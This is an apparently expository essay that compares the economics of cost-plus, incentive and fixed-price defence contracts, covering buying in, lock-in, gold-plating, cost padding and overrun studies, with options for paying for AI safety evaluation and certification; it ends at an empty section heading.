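# Cost-plus defence contracting as a model for paying for AI safety evaluation and certification

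## What are cost-plus contracts, and why compare AI certification with them?

Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer repays the seller's costs, within rules about which costs count, and adds a fee. Governments use these contracts to buy things that nobody has made before. During the Cold War, they bought many of their new weapons this way from a small number of firms. The arrangement has a poor reputation. In the usual account, firms promised too much for too little money, the work cost far more than they had said, and taxpayers covered the difference.

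Governments now want assurance that artificial intelligence is safe, and this assurance, like weapons, is hard to specify and to price. A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and many officials and legislators want someone to test those models and vouch for them. If the state pays for that work, it will again be buying from firms that know far more than it does, and nobody will be able to say in advance how much work is enough. Whether the same problems would recur depends on what went wrong with weapons contracts and on who would be selling what to whom.

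### Who pays when costs rise

Contract types differ mainly in who pays when the work costs more than expected. Hakimzadeh (2026), in *The Tyranny of Shipyard Cost-Plus Contracting*, gives an example from the naval shipyard he commands. A repair job has an estimated cost of $10 million and a fee of $700,000. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the fee stays the same even if costs rise. If they grow to $15 million, the Navy pays $15.7 million. The contractor still earns its full $700,000, though its margin falls from 7 per cent to about 4.7 per cent.

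Under a fixed-price contract, the two sides agree a price in advance, say $10.7 million for the same job, and the contractor receives that amount whatever the work costs. The same overrun would cost the contractor $4.3 million. An incentive contract falls between cost-plus and fixed-price. The buyer and seller set a target cost and a target profit, and agree how to split any overrun or saving.

One formula covers all three. Let T be the target cost, F the target profit or fee, C the actual cost, and s the share of any overrun or saving that falls to the contractor. The buyer pays

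P = C + F − s(C − T)

and the contractor keeps F − s(C − T). Setting s to 0 gives the cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, and setting it to 1 gives the fixed price. For the shipyard job, with an even split in the incentive contract, the sums come out as follows.

| Actual cost | Cost-plus-fixed-fee: buyer pays (contractor keeps) | Incentive, 50/50: buyer pays (contractor keeps) | Fixed price: buyer pays (contractor keeps) |
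|---|---|---|---|
| $8m | $8.7m ($0.7m) | $9.7m ($1.7m) | $10.7m ($2.7m) |
| $10m | $10.7m ($0.7m) | $10.7m ($0.7m) | $10.7m ($0.7m) |
| $15m | $15.7m ($0.7m) | $13.2m (−$1.8m) | $10.7m (−$4.3m) |

Real contracts add limits that the table leaves out. Under the *FAR Overhaul*, the current rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs the American government's purchasing, an incentive contract has either a price ceiling or a minimum and maximum fee. A cost-plus contract starts with an estimate of the total cost and also sets a ceiling, which the contractor exceeds at its own risk unless the contracting officer approves. But an official who refuses more money may be left with unfinished work, such as a half-completed ship repair.

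### The version that Congress banned

People who complain about cost-plus contracts are often thinking of a different kind, in which the fee is a percentage of what the contractor spends, so the contractor earns more by spending more. A 7 per cent fee on the shipyard job would be $700,000 if costs matched the $10 million estimate and $1.05 million if they reached $15 million.

The American government used such contracts widely in the First World War. Roser (1984) recounts in *Cost-Plus-Percentage-of-Costs in Government Contracts* that labour and material prices were so unstable that many firms refused to bid a lump sum, and others padded their bids with enormous contingency allowances. Percentage contracts got reluctant firms to work quickly, but they worried officials almost from the start. In July 1917 a conference of several departments concluded that a percentage fee set the contractor's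 interest against the government's, because it tempted him to inflate his own costs and his subcontractors'. Congress first banned the percentage fee in 1918, but only in government housing contracts. In 1940, as the country rearmed for another war, Congress banned it in a much broader class of military contracts and expressly allowed a fixed fee instead.

The classic explanation of the ban is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Muschany v. United States* (1945). The majority wrote that the danger lay in a contractor whose profit grew with costs that he had not yet incurred but that the government was already bound to pay. In that case, the War Department had hired an agent to secure land for a munitions plant in Missouri, on a commission of 5 per cent of each purchase price. Justice Black pointed out in dissent that the agent earned more when the land cost more. But the majority found no violation,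 because the government knew the exact price of each parcel when it accepted the offer. Congress had outlawed only a percentage of costs that were not yet fixed when the government committed itself. The ban is narrow enough that an arrangement can give someone a reason to push up the price and still be lawful.

The prohibition remains in the U.S. Code, so a contractor on a lawful cost-plus contract does not earn a bigger fee by running over budget. It still has little reason to economise, which is a milder fault. A fixed fee provides "only a minimum incentive to control costs", according to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 16.3* (2026). Hakimzadeh adds that, under a contract that pays by the hour, a contractor that spent $1 million on robotic welding to save $2 million of labour would be cutting the hours it bills for.

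American officials may reimburse costs only when they cannot define the work well enough for a fixed price, or cannot estimate its cost accurately enough. In April 2026, a presidential order, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (Federal Register, 2026), tightened this rule by making fixed prices the default across the government. The order cites about $120 billion that agencies committed to cost-reimbursement consulting contracts in the 2024 fiscal year, which shows that the form was still in use beyond weapons. Agency heads must now approve large cost-reimbursement contracts, except those for research and the early development of major systems.

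Whether an agency could use a cost-reimbursement contract for AI testing would depend largely on how officials classify the work. The Federal Acquisition Regulation prohibits these contracts for commercial services, so an agency could not use one to buy testing as an off-the-shelf service, but it could use one to buy testing as research. The rules also offer a hybrid contract that seems well suited to evaluation. The government pays a fixed sum for a stated amount of effort on a question it can describe only in general terms. It usually gets a report at the end, but the payment does not depend on the findings.

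### One buyer, one seller

An unusual market, as well as the form of the contract, shaped defence contracting. Economists call a market with one dominant buyer a monopsony. The industry's own trade body, the Aerospace Industries Association, applied the term in *Monopsony* (1973) to the federal government, the sole buyer of much of the industry's specialised output, with wide powers to dictate how firms bid, design and deliver.

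The government is in a strong position as the buyer before the contract, but that changes once it picks a winner. Government Executive (2014) reported that choosing one company to produce a system effectively ends the competition and gives that company a monopoly on later purchases of it. The factories and skills are highly specialised, and a second production line is expensive to build. One buyer then faces one seller, which economists call bilateral monopoly. *Market Power*, a set of University of Warwick lecture notes, describes the ministry as trying to get the best package it can for its cash, and the contractor as trying to extract the cash for the least effort.

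Dominy, Arnold and colleagues (2011), in *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition for Major Weapon Systems*, describe how the United States usually buys aircraft, ships, missiles and combat vehicles. Two firms, rarely more, compete for the development contract. The winner then supplies the system in yearly batches for as long as 20 years, negotiating each batch without a rival. Its returns tend to be higher than a competitive market would allow, and firms try hard to win the first contract because they expect those returns. The buyer keeps some leverage because it can order fewer units or turn to a substitute.

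Those yearly production contracts are ordinarily fixed-price, so the long dependence on a single supplier, which people tend to count among the faults of cost-plus, has most of its effect under fixed-price contracts. Interests also conflict within the government itself. *Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process* (Rogerson 1994) treats these conflicts as part of the problem, alongside those between government and firms.

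### What there is to buy in AI

In AI, evaluation means testing a model or examining a developer's safety practices, whether the evaluators work inside or outside the company. Red-teaming is a kind of evaluation in which testers try to make the system fail or do harm. Certification is a formal statement that a system or developer meets a standard. Customers, insurers and perhaps courts rely on that statement. An evaluator can report mixed findings, but a certifier has to decide whether the standard is met.

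Methods for evaluating AI systems are still immature, whereas a weapons buyer could at least test an aircraft by flying it. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) describe evaluation practice as strikingly thin, with much of it relying on static benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short tests that reveal little about how a system behaves in use.

Talk of "paying for AI certification" tends to run together three arrangements that have little in common beyond the certificate.

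In one arrangement, the government pays a developer to certify its own system, so the developer is reporting on a product it wants to sell. This is the closest to a weapons contract, because the company that builds the product also tests it and bills the government for the testing along with its other costs.

In another arrangement, the government pays an outside evaluator for information about somebody else's product. Like any contractor, the evaluator might run over budget or pad the work, but it has no model of its own to protect. It does need access to the model it is evaluating, which belongs to a company that may not have signed any agreement.

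The developer could instead pay an outside evaluator. No public money is involved, so taxpayers don't cover any overrun, and the worry is that the evaluator will go easy on its client. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposals of this type, in which government would license private "independent verification organisations" and developers would typically choose and pay the one that certifies them. This arrangement is closer to company auditing than to buying fighter jets.

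### The comparison as five claims

A search found no work that directly compares cost-plus contracting with AI certification. The closest is *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (Toh and Gledhill, 2025), which applies lessons from defence pricing and testing to the AI that the American military buys. Toh and Gledhill argue that a buyer with only one possible supplier needs certified figures for that supplier's costs, and that Congress has steadily narrowed the duty to provide them. They cite TransDigm, a spare-parts supplier that arranged for 95 per cent of its military contracts over two and a half years to fall below the threshold for disclosing costs. The Pentagon's inspector general found $20.8 million of excess profit.

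Toh and Gledhill's main example on testing is the Army's augmented-reality headset, for which the Army signed an agreement with Microsoft in 2018 worth up to $22 billion. Four years later, auditors found that officials had still not defined the minimum that soldiers would have to find acceptable. Toh and Gledhill also objected to a bill then before the Senate that would have let the military rely substantially on industry to test its own products.

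Their argument applies only indirectly to AI certification. They ask whether the military gets a fair price and a working tool, while certification is meant to protect people who never bought the model. The overcharging they describe also comes mostly from suppliers who do not have to reveal their costs, whereas a cost-plus contract calculates payment by adding those costs up. A 2026 Lawfare article treats frontier developers as government contractors who conform to their customer's wishes, but it also does not address how to pay for testing. The comparison therefore has to combine separate literatures on the economics of arms buying, procurement law and, more recently, AI audits. It leads to five claims.

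1. Sellers understate cost and risk in order to win the contract. The defence trade's name for bidding below expected cost is "buying in".
2. The buyer bears the overrun.
3. The buyer becomes locked in, unable to change supplier without great loss.
4. The work is over-elaborate, or "gold-plated": it includes features worth less to the final user than they cost. In AI this might mean a vast battery of tests that changes nobody's decision.
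5. Nobody independent checks the work.

Any one of these claims can be true without the others, and only the claim about overruns follows from the cost-plus form itself. A buyer can be just as locked in at a fixed price, as the yearly production contracts show. The claim that nobody checks is doubtful even for weapons, since the Pentagon has an office for operational testing that is separate from the firms that build the equipment. However, Toh and Gledhill report that the office has had major staff cuts.

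The word "overrun" also means something different for AI than for weapons. In a missile contract, it means spending more than the budget. A developer that certifies its own model might finish testing on budget and still understate the danger. The public would then bear a loss that clauses about allowable costs were not designed to divide.

How well the comparison holds also depends on who pays whom. All five claims could hold if the government pays a developer to certify itself. If the government pays an outside evaluator, lock-in would depend on how many competent evaluators there are and how easily a new one could get access to the models. If the developer pays the evaluator, the evaluator may be the dependent party, because it needs the next contract and the developer can hire someone else.

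## Why did arms contractors understate cost and risk, and why did governments pay?

A firm competing to build a new weapon usually knew more than the government about what the work would cost, and it usually stood to gain by giving a low estimate. Governments kept accepting low estimates after decades of overruns, partly because of what happened once a contract was awarded and partly because their own officials needed a low figure as much as the contractor did.

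### What the buyer cannot see

Before signing a contract, the seller knows things about its own costs that the buyer does not, so the buyer may pick the wrong seller or agree to the wrong price. Economists call this problem adverse selection. After signing, the buyer cannot see how hard the seller is trying to keep costs down, a problem economists call moral hazard.

In 1986 the French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole put both problems into one model of a government buying from a single firm. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the scientific background to Tirole's Nobel prize, sets out a simple version. The cost of the job is

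C = b − e

where b is what the job would cost this particular firm if it made no effort to economise, and e is the saving that its effort produces. The buyer sees C once the work is done, but never b or e. A final bill of $100 million might come from a firm that faced a $100 million job and did nothing to reduce it. It might equally come from a firm that faced a $120 million job and found $20 million of savings. An auditor could check every invoice and still not know which.

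Suppose one kind of firm can do a job for $80 million and another for $100 million, and the buyer does not know which kind it is dealing with. Either kind will accept a fixed price of $100 million and have a strong reason to economise, but the cheaper firm will make a profit of $20 million. It earns this profit, called an information rent, only because the buyer does not know its costs. A cost-plus contract eliminates the rent because the buyer pays whatever the job turns out to cost, but it also removes the firm's reason to economise, since the firm recovers every dollar it spends.

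Laffont and Tirole proved that the buyer does best by offering a menu of contracts. The firm announces the cost it expects, and the announcement sets both a lump sum and the share of any overrun that the firm will bear. A firm that announces the lowest possible cost gets a fixed price, while one that announces a higher cost bears only part of its overruns. This gives firms a reason to announce their costs truthfully, because a firm that names a low figure bears more of any overrun. But even this arrangement leaves most firms making less effort to cut costs than would be ideal, and leaves all but the costliest with some rent. High costs therefore do not prove that the contract was badly designed, and cost-plus is not always a mistake. The Academy cites a later result by the economist William Rogerson that, under certain assumptions, a menu of just one cost-plus contract and one fixed-price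 contract achieves at least three-quarters of the benefit of the full menu.

Under an ordinary cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the cost a firm announces does not affect how much of the risk it bears. The firm can therefore quote the low cost of an efficient firm and still have the government pay for any overrun, as an inefficient firm would want.

The model also assumes that the firm knows its own costs, which for a new weapon was only partly true. *How Elastic Is the Government's Demand for Weapons?* (Lichtenberg, 1989) summarises the view of Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer, whose 1962 book founded the economic study of arms buying, that weapons were unique in how much uncertainty they involved and how many sources it had. Some of the uncertainty was technical, such as whether an engine would work as planned, and some came from outside the project, such as a change in the enemy's forces.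 The government, in turn, knew more than the contractor about the threats and about which features it would give up to save money, as Dominy and colleagues point out.

A winning bid can be too low even when every bidder is honest. If three firms estimate a $100 million job at $80 million, $100 million and $120 million, the one that estimated $80 million is likely to win. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it means that an overrun alone does not show that anyone lied.

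### A bid of 70 for work that costs 100

Suppose instead that a firm knows the job will cost $100 million. It tells the government that the job will cost $70 million and asks for a fee of $7 million. An honest bid at the same rate of profit would have put the cost at $100 million and the fee at $10 million.

Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government repays the firm's costs of 100 and adds its fee of 7, paying 107 in total. If the firm must bear 20 per cent of the overrun of 30, its fee falls by 6 to 1 and the government pays 101. At a fixed price of 77, the firm spends 100 and loses 23.

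Even under cost-plus, a firm that understates its cost gives up 3 of the fee it could have asked for. It accepts that loss because a low figure helps it win the contract. The Potomac Institute's *Why Can't We Get Acquisitions Right* notes that proposed cost generally weighs heavily in the choice of supplier, so bidders have a strong incentive to propose the lowest credible figure.

Whether the low bid pays depends on the chance of winning and on what comes afterwards. Let m be the firm's profit on the first contract after a low bid. Let L be the later profit, from changes to the contract and from follow-on orders, that goes to whichever firm wins. If the low bid wins with probability p and a candid bid with probability q, the low bid is the better choice when

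p(m + L) > q(10 + L)

The table shows how much profit the firm must earn later for a low bid to be more profitable overall than a candid one. It covers two cases in which the low bid is certain to win: first if a candid bid would win half the time, and then if it would never win.

| Contract | Government pays | Firm's first profit (m) | Later profit needed if a candid bid wins half the time | Later profit needed if a candid bid never wins |
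|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee | 107 | 7 | None | None |
| Incentive, firm bears 20% | 101 | 1 | More than 8 | None |
| Fixed price | 77 | −23 | More than 56 | More than 23 |

Under a cost-plus contract, a low bid is profitable even if the firm never gets another order, provided that officials approve the spending above the original estimate. The same bid is very risky at a fixed price. The last column shows a market in which rivals also bid low. A candid firm wins nothing there, so the later profit needed to justify a low fixed-price bid falls from 56 to 23. More competition for the first contract can therefore make bids less truthful.

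Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.501-1 Definition* (2026), a bid below cost counts as buying in only if the firm expects to recover the shortfall later. It might do this by raising the contract amount after the award, for instance through overpriced changes, or by winning follow-on contracts at artificially high prices. This definition fits the fixed-price row of the table better than the cost-plus row, because a firm with a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract is not held to its estimate and so has no loss to recover.

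In the early 1960s the Pentagon tried making firms bear part of any overrun. Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts fell from 38 per cent of its awards in 1961 to 9.5 per cent in 1965, and the Secretary of Defense reported savings of at least 10 cents for every dollar moved to another type of contract. Oliver Williamson (1967), in *The Economics of Defense Contracting*, thought these savings might be "entirely specious". A firm that will be penalised for exceeding its target cost has a strong reason to argue for a high target, and the government's negotiators had less information with which to resist.

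Suppose that, on the same job, the firm bargains the target cost up to 115, with a fee of 7 and the same 20 per cent share. If the work costs 100, the firm keeps 3 of the apparent saving of 15, which brings its earnings to 10, and the government pays 110. Overruns are measured against a target that the firm helps to set, so the project is recorded as 15 under target even though the government paid 3 more than it would have under cost-plus. Williamson had no measurements of how often this happened, but the Pentagon had not published the basis of its 10-cent figure either.

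### After the rivals leave

Williamson calls a negotiation "locked-in" when the buyer has already chosen the contractor and only the terms remain open. He cites two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the Air Force, who found that this was common. In 1964 the Air Force cited differences in firms' capabilities to justify negotiating 95 per cent of its new purchases of complete weapons instead of holding price competitions.

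A firm losing money at a fixed price can now try to earn it back through design changes. New weapons rarely stay as first designed, and the price of each change has to be negotiated. Dominy and colleagues list the chance to profit from changes negotiated without a competitor among the benefits of winning development work. In the example, the firm has agreed to a price of 77 and is on course to lose 23. Halfway through, the armed service asks for a longer-range radio. Fitting it would cost the firm 15, and the firm quotes 38. Nobody else can fit a radio to a half-built aircraft that only this firm understands, so the service has to pay the quoted price if it wants the radio, and the firm's profit of 23 on the change cancels its loss.

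The buyer could cancel, but cancelling becomes less attractive as the work goes on. Suppose the finished weapon is worth 90 to the government. Officials approved it because they expected to pay 77, and would not have started if they had known they would pay 107. By the time the true cost is clear, they have spent 70, and another 30 will give them something worth 90. Finishing is then the sensible choice, even though starting was a mistake. Another firm would need much more than 30, because it would have to repeat work the first firm has already done. A contractor that can foresee this has little reason to fear exceeding its estimate.

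Fixed prices did not remove the problem, because a fixed price protects the buyer only if the buyer is prepared to let the supplier fail. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, introduced Total Package Procurement, under which a firm agreed a fixed price for an entire programme early in its development. McKinney, Gholz and Sapolsky recount in *Acquisition Reform* (1994) that several major programmes went over budget, which threatened the main contractors with bankruptcy and the military with the total loss of the weapons it was expecting.

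Economists treat this as a problem of commitment. Laffont and Tirole studied a government that can promise not to change a contract on its own but cannot promise to refuse a change that both sides want. When a contractor is near bankruptcy and a military service needs its weapon, both want a new price. Bidders who expect the price to be renegotiated will bid as though a fixed-price contract were partly cost-plus. The government's freedom to change terms can also hurt the firm. If a contractor spends its own money on machinery that lowers its costs, the government may respond by cutting the price, and a firm that expects this may not buy the machinery.

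The American Federal Acquisition Regulation requires contracting officers to stop contractors that bought in from recovering their losses through the pricing of changes or follow-on orders. It also recommends getting a price at the outset for as much of the programme as is practical, through multi-year contracts or options to buy more at a stated price. This works well for trucks, but setting an early price for the whole programme when nobody has designed the weapon yet would repeat the approach of Total Package Procurement.

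A bad reputation might have restrained contractors where the rules did not, but Williamson explains why it rarely did. A firm with a large overrun could point to higher wages, new technology or the service's own changes of mind. It was easy to show that these had occurred but hard to measure how much they had added to the cost, so nobody could say how much of the overrun was the firm's fault. Williamson calls such overruns "defensible".

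Under cost-plus, an expensive project could improve a firm's chance of winning the next contract, because the government paid for the firm's stock of engineers and equipment and officials gave weight to that stock when they awarded contracts. In a second book on weapons buying, published in 1964, Scherer observed that contractors hoarded engineers and skilled workers who were not needed for current work but would help them win more. They also kept jobs in-house that specialist suppliers could have done more efficiently.

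Williamson's remedy was to buy weapons in smaller pieces. If a second stage depends on the results of the first, the government can wait for those results before it negotiates the second contract. Both sides then know more, so the range of believable estimates is narrower and an overrun is harder to excuse. This assumes that engineers can separate the pieces cheaply, which is not always true.

The profits that follow the first contract can also be seen more favourably. Dominy and colleagues draw on a 1989 paper in which Rogerson describes them as a prize for giving the military what it wants. Under the fixed-price production contracts, a firm that cuts its costs keeps the saving for a year or two, until the next negotiation takes the lower costs into account. Because the government awards the prize one batch at a time, the contractor has a continuing reason to perform.

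Firms also spend some of the prize before they receive it. Lichtenberg notes that they put considerable money of their own into research during design competitions. A low bid can have a similar effect, since a firm that loses 23 on development because it expects to earn 23 extra on production has given the government its later profits in advance. The taxpayer may be no worse off over the whole life of the programme. The harm comes from the false price, because a government that picks a new weapon at 77 over an upgrade at 90 might have chosen the upgrade if it had known that the new weapon would cost 100.

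### Officials who wanted a low figure

Many people in government wanted the low estimate too. An armed service had to persuade the civilian leadership of the Pentagon, and then Congress, to pay for its new weapon, and a low estimate made that easier. Williamson thought that the services at least tacitly encouraged contractors to underestimate, and later agreed to pay them additional fees on the overrun.

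Williamson saw other advantages for officials. When nobody could say what a weapon ought to cost, critics could not show that officials had managed it badly. Members of Congress focused instead on what they could judge, such as excessive profits, salaries and entertainment, and a fixed fee kept profits from looking scandalous. Williamson also suggested that an underestimate gave the service more control over how the contractor did the work. He does not explain how, but a contractor that must keep asking for more money has good reason to stay on friendly terms with its customer.

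Government officials also valued friendly relations. Scherer reported that they deliberately avoided pressing for lower development costs because they expected a friendly contractor to do a quicker and better job. Williamson doubted that this approach worked. He added that civil servants tended to have lower status than the executives they negotiated with, which may have made them less willing to bargain hard.

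More recently, *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs (Revised)* (McNicol, 2022) describes how the optimism gets into the official figures. The programme manager, the official who runs a weapon's development, must compete with other managers for money and has several ways to make a programme look cheaper without changing what it is supposed to do. Analysts often predict an aircraft's cost from its weight, so underestimating the weight lowers the predicted cost. The plan may assume that the military will buy more units each year than its budget is likely to allow. Or it may count on unrealistically large savings from an innovation such as computer-aided design.

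A senior official must then approve the plan, and sometimes does so despite credible evidence that it is unrealistic. McNicol attributes this to the alternatives, which are often unpleasant too. When the budget is too small for everything the military is supposed to do, officials must delay some programmes, cancel others or accept weapons that do less. Starting a few programmes with very optimistic figures may look like a reasonable way to avoid these choices, and McNicol allows that it sometimes is. Some officials, particularly in the armed services, also do not consider later cost growth very damaging.

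If competition for money drives the optimism, programmes approved in lean years should exceed their estimates by more than those approved when money is plentiful. McNicol found this pattern among 156 completed American programmes. In the budget cycle from 1965 to 1986, unit costs grew by an average of 46 per cent for programmes approved in lean years and 18 per cent for those approved in good years. In the next cycle, the figures were 37 per cent and 2 per cent. Costs also grew less in high-priority programmes, which had less need to compete for funds.

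These results fit the theory but are not decisive. Once McNicol allowed for other influences, the effects of funding and priority were only marginally statistically significant, and his whole model accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Contractors are also likely to be keener to win work in lean years, so the same pattern could appear if firms were responsible for more of the optimism than officials were.

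There is less direct evidence about legislators. In *How Incentives and Overpromising by Public Officials Contribute to Cost, Schedule, and Performance Shortfalls*, Bieler (2010) argues that public officials, including elected ones, gain by promising more than a programme can deliver. He draws on economic theories of vote-trading and of politicians steering contracts to favoured places, and compares them with reports by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress. His graduate essay interprets other people's case studies, and it makes the motive plausible but does not measure its effect. According to McKinney and colleagues, Congress has generally resisted central control of weapons buying because a scattered system gives each member more opportunities to influence particular programmes.

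The GAO came to a similar view in 1992, when it described an "acquisition culture" in which all the participants, in government and in industry, had sought benefits from decisions about weapons. The Commission on Government Procurement (1972), which Congress had set up, complained that the government committed itself too early to a design assembled by many organisations. Firms then competed to build what the government had already decided it wanted, and found it easier to promise that than to come up with something better and demonstrate it.

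Government officials could go along with an estimate they doubted. If a contractor quoted 70 for work likely to cost 100, the programme office might suspect that 70 was too low but pass it upwards anyway, because 100 would have killed the programme. Congress would then vote on 70. This hurt taxpayers and anyone running a programme with an honest estimate, which looked expensive by comparison.

### Gold-plating, padding and caution

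The people who specify a weapon can also ask for capabilities that are not worth their cost. The usual explanation for this gold-plating is that officers like advanced equipment for its own sake. The economist Yukiko Hirao's *Quality versus quantity in arms races* quotes a defence analyst who observed that Americans sought the highest possible performance from each weapon, while Europeans tried to keep down cost and risk.

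Rogerson (1990), in *Quality vs. Quantity in Military Procurement*, showed that excessive quality can arise even if the military takes no private pleasure in sophistication. This happens because the military, as the expert, chooses a weapon's quality before the government chooses how many to buy. The military can therefore use quality to influence how much defence the government pays for.

An invented example shows how that could happen. A squadron of plain aircraft costs 10. The first squadron is worth 30 to the country, the second 15, the third 8 and the fourth 7. A squadron of advanced aircraft costs 20 and is worth 6 more than a plain one. The extra features are gold-plating, since they cost 10 and are worth 6.

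If the military chooses the plain aircraft, the legislature buys only two squadrons, because a third would cost 10 and be worth 8. The country gets defence worth 45. If the military chooses the advanced aircraft, successive squadrons are worth 36, 21 and 14. The legislature again buys two, for a total of 40, and the country gets defence worth 57. A military that cares about defence and not about cost will therefore choose the advanced aircraft. Four plain squadrons would also have cost 40 and been worth 60, which the military would have preferred. But the legislature would have paid for only two once the military had chosen the plain design.

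This works only if the legislature does not cut its order too sharply when each unit becomes more expensive. Lichtenberg's data suggest that it does not. He studied how the Pentagon changed its planned purchases of 84 major weapons as it revised their estimated costs. He estimated the elasticity of demand at 0.55, which means that a 10 per cent rise in unit cost reduces the number bought by about 5.5 per cent, so total spending rises. He left out programmes already cancelled, which may make the buyer seem more tolerant of rising costs than it was, although he notes that cancellations were rare. Hirao points out that the military can also have the opposite incentive, to hold quality down for fear that the government will buy fewer units. Rogerson finds only that quality can be too high under certain conditions.

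A contractor can also pad its costs, which means spending money that does nothing for the user in order to raise what the government pays. The fee on a lawful cost-plus contract does not grow with costs. Rogerson (1992), in *Overhead Allocation and Incentives for Cost Minimization in Defense Procurement*, found that padding could still be profitable because firms with several products divided their shared costs, or overhead, among them in proportion to the labour each one used.

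In his example, a firm makes one military and one commercial product. Each uses $100 of labour and carries half of the firm's $300 overhead, so each costs $250. The commercial product sells at the market price, while the government pays whatever the military product costs. If the firm spends another $100 on unnecessary labour for the military product, that product then uses two-thirds of the labour and is charged two-thirds of the overhead. Its cost rises to $400, so the government pays the firm $150 more because the firm wasted $100.

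Rogerson estimated from the accounts of four large aerospace companies that an extra dollar of labour on a well-funded contract with a single supplier brought in between $1.20 and $1.44. His figures show that firms had an incentive to pad their costs, but not how often they did. Auditors were badly placed to find out, because although they could check fairly well whether a firm had spent the money, they were fairly poor at judging whether it had needed to. Trying to eliminate padding altogether may also be unwise. Bougheas and Worrall (2001), in *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies*, show that the best contract tolerates some padding, because a stricter one would have to leave larger rents to low-cost firms.

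Justified caution can look like gold-plating on an invoice. Suppose a backup hydraulic system adds 10 to the cost of an aircraft programme. If it removes a 5 per cent chance of losing 300, it saves 15 on average and the buyer should want it. If it removes only a 1 per cent chance, it saves 3 and is gold-plating. The equipment and the bill are the same in both cases, and in both the aircraft will probably fly for years without needing the backup. To tell the cases apart, the buyer has to know the risk, which the contractor usually knows better.

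A fixed price gives the contractor a reason to leave out the backup whether or not the aircraft needs it, so it does not help the buyer decide whether it is needed. Laffont and Tirole extended their model to goods whose quality buyers cannot observe before purchase. They found that a strong concern for quality then favours weaker cost incentives, closer to cost-plus, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains.

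## Did cost-plus contracts cause the overruns?

The American government usually bought major weapons on cost-plus contracts in the years when costs exceeded estimates by the most. This overlap is the main support for the common view that the contracts caused the overruns. Testing that view means checking whether costs grew less under other contracts for similar work, and who paid when they still grew.

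### How much costs grew

The best-known measurement of the overruns comes from Peck and Scherer's 1962 book. Lichtenberg reports that the average weapon in their sample of about a dozen cost 3.2 times its original estimate, and only one cost less than double. Development took 36% longer than planned, but performance exceeded the original promises more often than it fell short of them.

A dozen programmes is a small sample, but Andrew Marshall and William Meckling at RAND got much the same result around that time. A 1986 RAND study by Michael Rich and Edmund Dews found that costs grew by a smaller percentage in the 1970s and 1980s than in the 1960s. It also found that civilian public projects, apart from roads and waterworks, had larger overruns than weapons programmes, in some cases much larger.

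The size of an overrun depends heavily on what is counted. Lichtenberg compared the cost estimates for his 84 weapons at the end of 1987 with those made around the start of full-scale development. After he excluded changes in the number ordered, the design and support equipment, the average increase was about 3 per cent, which he could not distinguish statistically from zero. Peck and Scherer's ratio does not exclude these changes, so some of the difference between 3 per cent and 220 per cent comes from how the overruns were measured.

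More recent overruns are smaller in percentage terms, though still large in dollars. *Unintended Consequences of Advocating Use of Fixed-Price Contracts in Defense Acquisition Practice* (Wang and San Miguel, 2011) cites a GAO study of 96 major programmes in 2008. About 70 per cent were over their estimates, and the overruns totalled $295 billion, or 26 per cent.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 programmes that the Pentagon expects to cost more than $2.4 trillion in total. Of the 72 major programmes with cost data, 46 had become more expensive, by a combined $122.08 billion, and 16 had become cheaper, by a combined $47.3 billion. One of the largest increases came from a plan to buy more aircraft carriers, which is not an overrun. The average major programme is now expected to take more than 12 years to deliver a first usable version. Programmes reported that immature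 technology, faulty software and poor test results were among the causes of their delays. Even on a fast-track route meant to take five years, 18 of the 40 programmes that entered between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology.

### Hard jobs get cost-plus contracts

Comparing overruns under different kinds of contract can be badly misleading. Under the rules, officials are supposed to use cost-plus for work they cannot price, so the projects most likely to overrun end up with cost-plus contracts.

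Suppose that routine jobs always overrun by 5 per cent and novel ones by 60 per cent, whatever the contract. Officials give fixed-price contracts to nine routine jobs and one novel one, and cost-plus contracts to nine novel jobs and one routine one. The average overrun will be about 10 per cent under fixed-price and 55 per cent under cost-plus. Cost-plus looks about five times worse, even though the type of contract had no effect on any of the 20 jobs.

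*Can Profit Policy and Contract Incentives Improve Defense Contract Outcomes?* (Arnold, McNicol and Fasana, 2009) reviews five earlier studies of incentive contracts. The earliest, from 1966, compared 43 incentive contracts with 93 cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. Costs grew by 6.3 percentage points less under the incentive contracts, but firms charged higher fees for taking the risk, which reduced the government's saving to 3.5 points. In a RAND study of 1,007 Air Force contracts, costs grew by 5.1 points less under fixed-price incentive contracts, or 2.1 points less after fees. Cost-plus contracts with an incentive fee did only 0.6 points better than those with a fixed fee.

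These gaps are small, and the incentive may explain little of them. If bearing part of the overrun made firms more careful, a firm that bore 40 per cent of it should have controlled its costs better than one that bore 10 per cent. Neither study found this pattern. *An Examination of Recent Defense Contract Outcomes in the Incentive Environment* (Parker, 1971) even found that contracts with large contractor shares tended to overrun. A 2001 study did find less cost growth where the contractor's share was larger, but it covered only 26 contracts. Arnold and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent benefit may arise because officials give safer projects the contracts that put more risk on the firm.

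They also examined their own set of 294 completed contracts, including 72 firm-fixed-price ones, a type that the Pentagon used for some development work from the 1970s to the 1990s. Work under the fixed-price contracts cost on average about 14 per cent more than budgeted, compared with about 3 per cent for the 31 cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. Both figures are probably too low, because officials had reset the budget during more than three-quarters of the contracts in each group. The figures show that a fixed price did not keep development costs close to budget, although the contractor was supposed to pay for any overrun. They do not show that fixed prices make costs grow, just as the raw comparison in the other direction does not show that cost-plus does.

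Arnold and colleagues still concluded from all their evidence that contracts with incentive or award fees generally had less cost growth than those without. But they thought the Pentagon could not realistically improve its results much by using more of these contracts, because firms would bargain for higher targets in return.

### What the switch of the 1960s showed

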